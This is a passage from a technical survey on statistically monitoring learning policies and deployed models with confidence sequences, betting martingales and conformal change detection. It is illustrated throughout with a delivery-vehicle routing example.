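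Finding a stable policy is harder than finding a stable predictor. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if the environment is not too sensitive and the objective includes a regularising term. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this result to problems with too many states to list in a table. A stable policy can still be far from the best one, as with the 30% share of fast trips, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead.

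*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that random mixtures no longer remove the need for assumptions. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environments the mixture creates. Mandal constructs a case in which, for every mixture, some other policy would earn more by at least a fixed amount. The difficulty is that another policy would visit other states, where the transitions also change with the deployed policy. A weaker property, local stability, is always achievable. It weights comparisons between actions by how often the deployed policy visits each state, so a policy can be locally stable even when a much better plan passes through states it rarely reaches.

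Mandal recovers approximate global stability if the transitions vary only within a limited range, but an error remains even with unlimited data. For a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and a range of 0.001, this error cannot fall below about 0.1, up to a constant factor. The algorithm's guaranteed error is of order 1,000, but total reward cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is uninformative at this horizon. These results concern a policy's average return, and none of them bounds the cost of a single episode.

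## How can the average cost of a changing policy be tracked at every moment?

A cost bound is a value that the cost of a single episode does not exceed, with a stated probability. An interval for expected cost estimates an average, so it narrows as data accumulate, but a cost bound must still cover the variation in cost between episodes.

A team that must keep average cost within a limit needs an interval for that cost that stays correct while the policy changes and the team keeps checking the interval.

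### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to contain the true average with probability 95% only at a sample size the team fixes in advance. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams break this condition by collecting more data and recomputing the interval when the result for a promising policy is inconclusive. The final sample size then depends on the data, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

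The chance of error grows with the number of checks. If costs are normally distributed and a team checks after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true average is about 19%. With 100 batches it is about 37%, and a team that never stops checking is certain to get such an interval eventually.

A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the target at once, however long the team watches. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that this is equivalent to a valid interval at any stopping time, even one the team chooses by looking at the data.

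The simplest construction divides the allowed probability that the bound fails among all sample sizes, giving size n a share proportional to 1/n². *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses it to bound the error rate of a deployed system. For costs between 0 and 10 and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the margin above the measured average after 1,000 episodes is 0.93, compared with 0.39 for a bound checked only once. The paper assumes independent episodes from one distribution, but a learning policy does not produce such episodes.

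### A bet against the limit

A betting argument gives tighter results and does not need independence. Suppose a team claims that each episode misses its bound with probability at most 10%, given everything before it. A sceptic starts with capital of 1 and bets against the claim. Each miss multiplies the capital by 1.9, and each hit multiplies it by 0.9. If the miss probability is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, and if it is lower, the average factor is below 1. While the claim is true, the capital therefore has no tendency to grow. It is called a test martingale, or more precisely a test supermartingale, because it may tend to shrink.

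By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that the sceptic's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The average capital cannot exceed 1 under any stopping rule, including one where the sceptic stops on reaching 20. If the sceptic reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above 1. The team can therefore reject the claim when the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim.

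After the delivery vehicle's share of fast trips rises to 80%, the old bound of 0.93 fails on about 30% of trips. In ten typical trips the capital grows by a factor of 1.9³ × 0.9⁷, or about 3.3, so it reaches 20 after about 25 trips. Smaller violations take much longer to show:

| True miss rate | Episodes to reach 20 with factors 1.9 and 0.9 | Episodes with the best factors for that rate |
|---|---|---|
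| 12% | capital shrinks | about 1,400 |
| 15% | about 450 | about 250 |
| 20% | 68 | 67 |
| 30% | 25 | 19 |
| 50% | 11 | 6 |

In general, each loss multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is the loss between 0 and 1, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. The example uses λ = 1. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of claim and lets λ range from 0 to just below 1/ε, so that the capital never becomes negative. The bet may depend on all past losses but not on the coming one. The paper's rule raises the bet when past losses average far above the limit and vary little.

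The same test works for average cost. Dividing costs by 10 turns a limit of 1 into ε = 0.1. A breakdown then multiplies the capital by 1.9, and an ordinary trip multiplies it by 0.9 to 1. When 80% of trips are fast, the average cost is 2.78, and the capital reaches 20 after about 26 trips.

### Why the policy may change at every episode

The proof uses the fact that, given the past, each episode's expected loss is at most ε. The expected factor is therefore at most 1 + λ(ε − ε) = 1, so multiplying the current capital by it cannot increase the capital on average. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the capital ever becomes large.

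The proof doesn't require exchangeable episodes, a fixed policy or a known update rule. The policy may update after every episode on the same losses that change the capital, and the road may wear down in response. Unlike the weights for feedback shift, the test can be run without knowing what the learner would have done if the data had arrived in another order. The loss must have known limits, and the team must observe it for every episode.

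A rejection is evidence that the limit was broken at some episode, but does not identify which one. Low capital is weak evidence of safety, because with the fixed factors above, the capital tends to shrink at any miss rate below about 14%. To show that the average is within the limit, the team needs an upper confidence bound.

The team can track the average cost by betting. For every possible value of the average, it runs a separate test that starts with a capital of 1 and bets against that value. It keeps the values for which the capital has never reached 1/δ. The probability that the capital for the true value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the remaining set contains the true value at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

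### Tracking a policy that is not running

A team may also want to estimate a candidate policy's average cost from data that another policy collects. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gave the first confidence sequences for this problem. The method multiplies each logged outcome by its policy ratio, which makes the average of the weighted outcomes equal to the candidate's average.

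If the logging policy takes the fast route on 10% of trips and the candidate would take it on 80%, the ratios are again 8 and 0.22. The weighted average is 0.1 × 8 × 3.35 + 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 2.78, which is the candidate's true average cost. But a single breakdown enters the calculation as a cost of 80, so the variance is about 11 times what it would be if the candidate were running, and the team needs about 11 times as many trips for the same precision.

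A prediction of each action's cost reduces the variance. Applied to costs instead of misses, the doubly robust estimate for one episode is

candidate's predicted average cost + policy ratio × (actual cost − predicted cost)

The prediction may use only earlier episodes. With perfect predictions of 3.35 for the fast route and 0.5 for the cautious one, the variance falls by about a third. It doesn't fall further because the model cannot predict which trips will break down.

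Karampatziakis and colleagues proved their result for one fixed logging policy and independent episodes. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend it to a logging policy that learns. The policy ratio for each episode then uses the logging probabilities at that moment, which may depend on the whole past. Their intervals also do not require a known upper limit on the ratios. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most ratios are 5 and the largest is 1,000, so an interval that scales with the largest ratio would be needlessly wide, whereas their intervals scale with the measured variance.

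The capital must still never become negative, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the cost predictions on episodes with large ratios. In their simulations, a looser cap gave wider intervals at the start and narrower ones later.

These methods require known action probabilities and, like propensity weighting, a logging policy that gives some probability to every action the candidate might take. Thompson sampling qualifies without forced exploration, as long as the team can compute its probabilities. Contexts and costs may drift over time, but they may not depend on earlier actions. If the logging policy wears down the road, for example, the interval still covers the candidate's average cost per trip on the road as the logging policy left it. It doesn't cover what the candidate would have cost if it had been in charge from the start, because the road would then have been in a different state.

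In an image-classification test, Karampatziakis and colleagues measured how many samples it took to establish at the 99% level that a candidate was better than the running policy, when the true difference in accuracy was about 17 percentage points. The off-policy sequence needed 657 logged samples, while an ordinary trial that deployed both policies needed 440, half under each. However, the off-policy sequence never exposed anyone to the candidate, which matters to a team deciding whether to release an update.

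*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) applies the sequences to several candidates at once. The method divides the allowed error among the candidates and drops any candidate whose best plausible value is below the worst plausible value of another. Molitor replayed an adaptive experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared eight ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The method would have dropped two of them after about 1,000 users and three more, one at a time, after about 4,000, 11,000 and 13,000. It could not rule out any of the remaining three.

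In Molitor's simulations, the method needed about 20% fewer samples on average than a fixed-size trial when the best policy's real advantage was 25% larger than the trial's planners had assumed. It needed about 60% to 80% fewer when the advantage was two to three times the assumed size. The guarantee assumes that each candidate's average stays constant, which fails if users get tired of a message.

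### A fixed target or a moving one

The betting sequences above estimate one fixed number. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the policy's value changed abruptly at episode 1,000, and the sequence for a fixed value then stopped covering the true average. This happened because the capital for a candidate value tests whether that value was correct at every episode, and no single value is correct both before and after a change.

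For a policy that keeps learning, the natural target is the running average, which is the mean over all episodes so far of each episode's expected cost given the past. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct a confidence sequence for this average that allows the expected cost to change in any way. It uses the running total of the outcomes and their measured variance instead of the product of bets. If the team tracks the policy that is actually running, every policy ratio is 1 and the team needs no action probabilities.

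They give two versions. One narrows at the best possible rate as data accumulate, and the other is much tighter at the sample sizes they simulated. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, derive a simpler formula for an average that changes over time. It was the tightest explicit formula they found for up to about a million samples.

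Adaptive conformal inference controls the number of misses that actually occurred, which can differ by chance from the average miss probability. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) adds a confidence sequence to cover the difference. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, the average miss probability after T episodes is at most 10% plus 21/T, plus the margin of the confidence sequence. The 21/T term is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 episodes, and both it and the margin shrink to zero as T grows.

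### What a running average hides

Suppose the vehicle has made 10,000 trips under the old policy, at an average cost of 0.785. An update then raises the share of fast trips to 80% and the average cost per trip to 2.78, far above the limit of 1. After m more trips the running average is

(7,850 + 2.78m) ÷ (10,000 + m)

This passes 1 only after about 1,210 trips. By then the new policy has had about 290 breakdowns, compared with 36 under the old one. The delay is proportional to the length of the safe record, so it is about 120 trips after a record of 1,000 and about 12,000 after a record of 100,000. A confidence sequence raises the alarm later still, because its lower limit must also pass 1.

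Testing the stricter claim that the expected cost is within the limit at every episode does not remove the delay by itself. With a constant bet of λ = 1, the sceptic's capital shrinks by about 3% per trip under the old policy. After 10,000 safe trips it is around 10⁻¹³⁴, and it takes about 2,700 trips under the new policy to get back up to 20. Timans and colleagues prove a delay bound that also grows with the time before the change.

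Their own rule avoids this loss by betting nothing while the average past loss is below the limit. But if that average covers the whole record, the rule starts betting only after about 1,210 trips.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tracks the running average error of image classifiers that update themselves on each new batch of unlabelled data. An alarm sounds when the lower limit on this average exceeds the error on the original data by more than a set tolerance. Under severe image noise, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps. It also sounded for a model whose updates had made it assign every image to the same class. The noise was severe from the first step, so the experiment does not show how quickly the alarm would sound after months of good performance.

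### Windows and restarts

One remedy is to look only at recent episodes. In their main experiment, Timans and colleagues estimated the mean and variance from the last 50 observations while monitoring outlier detection as the share of outliers rose in steps. They set a 10% limit on both the error rate and the false-alarm probability. Comparing the raw running average with the error limit raised many false alarms, while the betting test controlled false alarms but reacted later. They warn that a shorter window makes false alarms more likely.

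The vehicle's old policy has a true average cost of 0.785, but its average over a window of 100 trips exceeds 1 about 10% of the time. A longer window gives a steadier average but takes longer to reflect a change. *E-detectors* (2022) points out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the team doesn't know in advance.

Restarting avoids the choice. The team starts a new bet at every episode, each with its own capital, and adds up the capitals. The bet that starts on the day of the update has no safe record to overcome. The false-alarm guarantee depends on how much each bet starts with:

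- If every bet starts with a capital of 1, the total will eventually reach any threshold by chance. The guarantee then concerns the average run length, meaning the average time to a false alarm while the claim is true. *E-detectors* proves that it is at least the threshold, without assuming independent data.
- If the starting capitals add up to 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at most 5%, as for a single bet. Bet number j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)), for example.

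| Test after 10,000 safe trips | Trips from the update to the alarm | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | about 2,700 | at most 5%, ever |
| Restarts with starting capitals that add up to 1 | about 190 | at most 5%, ever |
| Restarts with a capital of 1 each, threshold 10,000 | about 80 | at least 10,000 trips on average |

Restarting with shrinking capitals therefore keeps the lifetime guarantee and still detects the bad update in about 190 trips, during which the vehicle breaks down about 45 times. Accepting an occasional false alarm weakens the guarantee but reduces the number of breakdowns to about 19. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the weaker guarantee for systems in which a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

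Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build restarted tests whose weights determine which of the two guarantees holds. These tests look for any change and do not require knowing the distribution before or after it. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) detects such changes by starting a new confidence sequence at every observation and raising an alarm when the intervals no longer share a value. For changes in an average, the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) confirms in simulations. A change half as large therefore takes about four times as long to find. An update that lowers the cost would also set off these alarms, so bets against a fixed limit work better for a team that has one.

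### Tracking the whole distribution of costs

An average does not show how much costs vary, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues also construct a band around the cumulative distribution of a candidate policy's outcomes. The band holds at every moment and for every quantile simultaneously, even if the logging policy keeps learning.

With such a band, a team can read off cost bounds for miss rates of 10%, 5% and 1% after seeing the data, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated probability. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this for a single log, because its coverage is an average over possible logs. In a simulation where the logging policy chose between two actions at random, the band narrowed visibly as the number of episodes grew from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000.

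The result assumes that the candidate's cost distribution stays the same, which fails if the road wears down.

### Episodes with many actions

The tests of the running policy apply unchanged to reinforcement learning, because a whole episode can count as one observation if its total cost has a known limit. The actions within the episode may depend on each other in any way.

Tracking a candidate from another policy's episodes is harder because the ratios multiply over the steps. The average squared ratio largely determines how many episodes the estimate needs. In the earlier 100-step example, where the new policy picks the first of two actions with probability 52.5% instead of 50%, the largest possible ratio is 131, but the average squared ratio is only about 1.28, so intervals that scale with the measured variance can still be useful. If the candidate picks the first action with probability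 80%, the average squared ratio is about 2 × 10¹³, and no realistic log has enough episodes.

One way to avoid the product is to estimate the environment. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies confidence sequences to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of environments with states and actions. A team that keeps such sequences for the costs and for the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) can bound a candidate's average cost at every moment by the lowest and highest values that are still plausible. This suits environments whose transition probabilities stay fixed, but not a road that wears down with use.

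When both policies can run, a team can build a betting confidence sequence for the difference between their scores and stop when it excludes zero. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that, on every simulated robot-control task and with every learning algorithm tested, this approach needed more trials to reach a decision than a test designed specifically for comparing policies.

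## How can one detect a change that the calibration did not allow for?

A team can test the assumption behind its conformal bounds, which is that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration data or differ from them only in a known way. The rank argument that produces the bounds also produces a p-value for each new episode, and the test needs only these p-values.

### Conformal p-values and bets against them

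A conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the newest, that are larger than the newest one. Scores equal to the newest, including the newest itself, count for a random fraction u between 0 and 1:

pₙ = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) ÷ n

If the score is the cost, a small p-value means the trip had an unusually high cost. When the episodes are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, and the random fraction fills the gaps between ranks. The p-value is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

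Successive p-values are also independent. If someone knows the values of the first n scores but not their order, learning which one came last leaves the others in random order, so the earlier p-values are still uniform.

The sceptic from the previous section can bet against this uniformity by picking a number e before each episode, usually −1, 0 or 1, and then multiplying the capital by

1 + e(p − 0.5)

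The capital grows after small p-values when e = −1 and after large ones when e = 1. When p is uniform, the average factor is exactly 1, however the sceptic chooses e from past p-values. The capital is then a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1% if nothing has changed, so the team can raise an alarm at 100.

Suppose the vehicle's first nine trips had losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The sceptic starts betting at trip 10 with e = −1, and u is 0.5 each time.

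| Trip | Cost | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 2.07 |
| 14 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.76 |

After three breakdowns in six trips, the capital is only 1.76, because no single trip can multiply it by more than 1.5. With a long log from the old policy, the capital grows by about 5% per trip once the share of fast trips jumps to 80%, and it reaches 100 after about 92 trips.

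The sceptic doesn't know in advance which value of e will increase the capital. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which splits the capital equally among three accounts that set e to −1, 0 and 1. Before each episode, it pools 1% of every account and shares the pool equally. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then fed them red wines. The median delay before the alarm ranged from 55 wines, for a neural network scored by its signed error, to 720, for a support vector model scored by its absolute error. With a score that measured only how far each wine's chemistry lay from the training data, without using the quality ratings, it was 29.

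### Why a learning policy defeats the plain test

Policy updates break exchangeability, so a learning policy will eventually set off this alarm even if the environment is stable. The alarm does not indicate whether the change is bad. If the vehicle goes from 80% fast trips back to 10%, breakdowns fall from 24% to 3% of trips, and a bet with e = 1 reaches 100 after about 61 trips, so this helpful update sets off the alarm sooner than the harmful one did.

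The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the vehicle halves its share of fast trips to 5% while ice doubles the fast route's breakdown rate to 0.6. Breakdowns still make up 3% of all trips, so the costs have the same distribution as before and no test based on them can detect the change. The 0.93 bound still holds on 90% of trips overall, but its coverage on fast trips has fallen from 65% to 37%. If the policy later takes more fast trips, the undetected change will lead to high costs.

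### Weighted p-values in WATCH

A better test for a learning policy checks whether the data changed only in the way the policy's own change predicts. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) build such a test in *WATCH*. They replace the equal counts in the p-value with weights, so the p-value becomes the share of the total weight on larger scores. If the weights are right, the p-values are uniform even after the shift the policy causes.

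When the vehicle moves to 80% fast trips, the weights are the policy ratios, 8 for fast trips and 0.22 for slow ones. Breakdowns then carry 24% of the weight in the log, which matches their rate in the new trips, so the capital has no tendency to grow. If ice also raises the fast route's breakdown rate to 0.6, 48% of trips have a breakdown, and the capital from betting with e = −1 reaches 100 after about 65 trips.

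WATCH handles changes in a prediction model's inputs, such as the age of patients. It estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A second, unweighted martingale tracks only the inputs, and the main test starts weighting when this martingale passes a threshold. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the outcome law has probably changed, and if both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct.

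That diagnosis is less reliable for a policy that learns. The action counts as an input, so the input martingale will rise after any large policy update. If extra traffic also wears down the fast road, both martingales rise, and the rule attributes the change to the inputs even though the outcome law has also changed. A team that records its action probabilities can check directly whether the old log had enough trips on each route.

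An alarm from the weighted test rejects the combined claim that the outcome law is unchanged and the weights are correct. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) makes this point about a related test on a small batch of new outcomes, and notes that the absence of a rejection confirms neither assumption. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) studies whether a team can confirm, episode by episode, that proposed weights are adequate before calibrating with them. The weights must be fixed beforehand, and the paper suggests a known policy change as one source for them.

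In the experiments, weighting removed many unnecessary alarms. On US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the test set towards younger, better-educated people, whose spending is easier to predict. Coverage of the ordinary intervals rose above the 90% target, but the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted version narrowed its intervals, kept its coverage and stayed below the alarm threshold.

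They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. With mild corruption, the weighted test averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms on handwritten digits, against 25.4 for the unweighted test, and 12.2 against 34.3 on small colour photographs. But it had slightly more missed alarms in both cases. On the most severely corrupted photographs, the weighted test was faster, with an average delay of 130 images against 170.

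WATCH is designed to raise the alarm sooner when the newest episode carries so much weight that its prediction set would contain every outcome. The vehicle's first trip on a route missing from the log would trigger this rule.

### The assumption that earlier versions omitted

The false-alarm guarantee needs independent p-values, and correct weights alone don't ensure independence. The first four versions of the paper stated the theorem without a condition called bag sufficiency, which the fifth version added. Under this condition, each new observation may depend on the past observations but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory.

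Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and otherwise it is another coin flip. With exactly correct weights, each p-value is uniform on its own. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2, so a sceptic who then bets e = −1 increases their capital by 8.3% on average, even though the tested hypothesis is true.

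The paper's experiments are unaffected, because they test a hypothesis under which the observations are independent. The condition does matter for learning policies. A learner that retrains on its whole log and ignores the order satisfies it, provided the costs depend only on the current action. The order-dependent learners that the recursion for permutation weights excludes do not satisfy it.

With two routes and no context, a team can avoid both the weights and the condition by ranking each trip only among earlier trips on the same route. The fast route's costs come from the same distribution whenever the vehicle takes it, so their p-values are uniform and independent. The policy affects only how many of them the team sees. Running one test per route, each with a threshold of 100, keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 2%.

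The method is slow to detect a change on a route the policy rarely takes. If the fast route's breakdown rate doubles to 0.6, even the best possible bet needs about 24 fast trips to detect it. That takes about 240 trips in total if the policy takes the fast route 10% of the time, as it did before, and about 30 at the new share of 80%. The method also fails if the policy's inputs include the weather and the weather affects the outcome, because a change in when the vehicle takes the fast route then looks like a change in the route itself.

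### Fixed or growing calibration data

If each new episode joins the log, the guarantee is exact, but a lasting change gradually stops looking unusual. In the table above, the p-value of a breakdown rose from 0.05 to 0.10 in six trips. If the vehicle moves to 80% fast trips after only 99 old ones, then with e = −1 the capital typically peaks at about 9 after about 110 trips and then shrinks, so in many runs it never reaches 100. With 1,000 old trips, the alarm takes about 100 trips, close to the 92 for a fixed log. Vovk and colleagues saw the same effect in some of their wine tests, where the capital stopped growing once red wines no longer looked unusual.

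A fixed log avoids this, but its own sampling error affects every p-value. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows that this error persists no matter how many new cases arrive. If 99 calibration trips happen to give a bound with 87% coverage instead of 90%, a well-chosen bet on misses reaches 100 after about 1,000 trips, even if the environment has not changed. The alarm then wrongly signals a change, although the coverage really is too low.

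WATCH fixes its calibration set once weighting starts, to save computation. Prinster and colleagues concede that the guarantee then holds only if, among other conditions, the calibration set is large enough for its scores to match their true distribution. Drawing a new calibration set for every episode would restore independence, but few teams have that much data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses 500 scores from harmless prompts and reports false alarms in at most 1% of test streams. However, it draws those streams from the same 500 scores and claims no proven guarantee.

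### When to restart the bet

Like the cost tests, these martingales are slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) constructs an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the quiet period, even though the bet matches the change. After 10,000 quiet episodes, the delay in that example would be at least about 900 episodes.

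Their remedy, as in the cost tests, is to start a new bet at every episode. The delay then grows only like log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, where T is the length of the quiet period. This divergence equals the average growth in log capital per episode under the best possible bet. For the vehicle's update it is about 0.31, so the formula gives a delay of about 29 trips after 10,000 quiet ones. In their simulations, restarting detected changes up to about 350 times faster than a single martingale. The theory assumes independent episodes and one change, so it does not cover a policy that updates repeatedly.

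A team that knows when its policy is updated can restart the test with each version and calibrate on that version's episodes. The policy is then fixed during each test, so an alarm suggests that the environment has changed. But each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 versions can be as high as 50%.

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, instead reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This speeds up detection, but the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. The team can still choose a threshold by simulation if episodes are exchangeable and the bets depend only on past p-values. According to *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026), feeding uniform random numbers into the betting rule under these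 conditions reproduces exactly how it behaves when there is no change.

### Bets that fit the change

The bet 1 + e(p − 0.5) responds only to the average p-value, but the vehicle's update mainly adds p-values below 0.03. The best possible bet for this change would multiply the capital by 8 after each p-value below 0.03 and by 0.78 after any other. The capital would then reach 100 after about 15 trips instead of 92. The team has to choose such a bet before it sees the change.

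Some changes leave the average p-value at 0.5, for example if very high and very low costs both become more common. To detect these, *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) replaces the straight line with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that have more bends at higher degrees. The second-degree bet uses 6p² − 6p + 1, which gains capital when p-values cluster near 0 and 1. A strategy that combines four degrees, with five bet sizes for each, must divide its capital among 625 combinations, so the paper's faster version adapts each degree separately.

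In 1,000 repetitions of the wine test, betting on the first two degrees cut the median delay only slightly at the usual threshold of 100, from 86 wines to 83. At a threshold of a million, it cut the median delay from 165 to 141, so the extra degree matters most when a team requires very strong evidence.

The best speed for moving capital between bets depends on the kind of change. Slow drift gives weak evidence in one direction for a long time, which favours leaving capital where it is, while sudden changes favour moving it faster. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends averaging five speeds when the kind of change is unknown. One of the five effectively never bets, which keeps the total capital above one fifth, but its share cannot grow, so it does not shorten the delay after a long quiet period.

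A growing log makes slow drift harder still, because each small step enters the calibration data before the next one arrives.

### Following the loss directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that conformal martingales react to harmless changes. Their test raises an alarm only when the average loss has risen by more than a tolerance. It compares an upper confidence bound on the old loss, computed from held-out data, with a confidence sequence for the new loss. The loss must have known bounds, and the team must eventually see the outcomes. The new data may drift in any way as long as the episodes are independent.

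In one experiment, prediction sets for photographs had a 10% miss rate, and the tolerance was 5 percentage points. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the alarm. This test is the more direct one for a learning policy, because an update that reduces misses will not trigger it and the team needs no model of the learner. The tests of a cost limit in the previous section do not even need independent episodes.

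The martingales usually detected the change faster in the comparison by Prinster and colleagues, who changed how outcomes depend on inputs in three datasets and averaged the detection delay over 200 runs. The first two result columns use a 1% lifetime false-alarm probability, and the last two use restarted tests that run for at least 20,000 episodes on average before a false alarm.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Loss test | Restarted martingale | Restarted loss test |
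|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

One reason for the gap is that a p-value uses the whole score, whereas the loss here records only whether the prediction set missed. The loss test also has to allow for uncertainty about the old miss rate. With restarts, the advantage nearly disappears on two of the three datasets. The changes came only 100 episodes after deployment, so the comparison gives little evidence about detection after a long period without change.

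The two approaches work well together. A martingale can prompt an investigation, and the loss test can decide whether to withdraw the policy.

### After the alarm

By the time an alarm sounds, some bounds have already failed. For the vehicle's jump to 80% fast trips, the old bound of 0.93 misses on about 30% of trips until someone reacts:

| Test | Trips until the alarm | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|
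| Best possible bet, started at the update | about 15 | 4 |
| e = −1, started at the update | about 92 | 27 |
| e = −1, started 10,000 trips earlier | about 9,100 | 2,700 |

A small change can cause more extra misses before detection than a large one. If the share of fast trips rises only to 20%, the miss rate goes from 10% to about 13%, and the best possible bet takes about 380 trips to reach 100. Those trips include about 11 more misses than they would at a 10% rate, compared with 3 for the large change.

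The first response should therefore protect the next trip. The vehicle can return to the cautious route, which is its fallback policy, or use a bound of 10 on fast trips. The team can pause learning while it looks for the cause. If the vehicle stops driving fast, the team needs inspections or a few test trips to see whether the route has recovered.

Next, the team has to decide which data to keep. Hallberg Szabadváry passes on a suggestion from Vovk and colleagues to run a martingale backwards from the newest episode until it raises an alarm, and to retrain on the episodes it has covered. If retraining takes long, the team can adjust the forecasts in the meantime using the winning bets, which show where new outcomes now tend to fall.

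New bounds need calibration episodes from after the alarm, because the alarm usually follows a run of bad trips. The episodes just before it therefore contain more breakdowns than the new policy normally produces. For the vehicle, a few dozen new trips are enough.

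## Should updates be released in frozen versions or applied continuously?

Freezing a policy between updates restores the ordinary conformal guarantee, because each frozen policy can have its own calibration data. However, the team must collect that data before it can guarantee anything about the new policy, and the environment may change in the meantime. Frozen versions therefore suit environments that change little during calibration, while continuous updating suits those that change faster.

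A version is a policy frozen between two updates. The frozen scheme repeats five steps:

1. Train a new policy on the data so far.
2. Freeze it.
3. Run the frozen version on new episodes and record their costs.
4. Set the bound by split conformal prediction, using only these costs.
5. Release the version with its bound.

A frozen version uses the same policy for all its episodes. If the environment is stable and episodes do not affect each other, the calibration episodes and the later ones are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. The guarantee holds for every version that training could have produced, so it doesn't matter how the old log shaped the policy. The guarantee can fail if the calibration episodes were also used to train that version, as explained earlier.

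While a frozen version is deployed, a copy of the policy can keep training in the background, and the episodes that calibrated that version can help train the next.

### How many episodes a version needs

A finite bound with miss rate α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration episodes, which is 9 for a 90% bound, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At these minimum sizes, the bound is the largest cost in the calibration set, and its true coverage varies a lot between sets. The table gives the standard deviation of true coverage in percentage points.

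| Calibration episodes | 90% bound | 99% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | infinite bound | infinite bound |
| 99 | 3 | 1 | infinite bound |
| 999 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 9,999 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 episodes for calibration. At that size, about one calibration set in seven (0.998⁹⁹⁹, or 13.5%) gives a bound that misses at least twice as often as intended. A team that wants to be 95% sure that a particular version's bound covers at least 99.9% of episodes needs 2,995 calibration episodes.

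### Choosing versions by their bounds

The guarantee averages over all calibration sets, so it fails if the team acts only on the favourable ones. In the earlier example, picking the lowest of ten valid 90% bounds reduced coverage to about 85%. A rule for approving releases can also reduce coverage, even with a single candidate.

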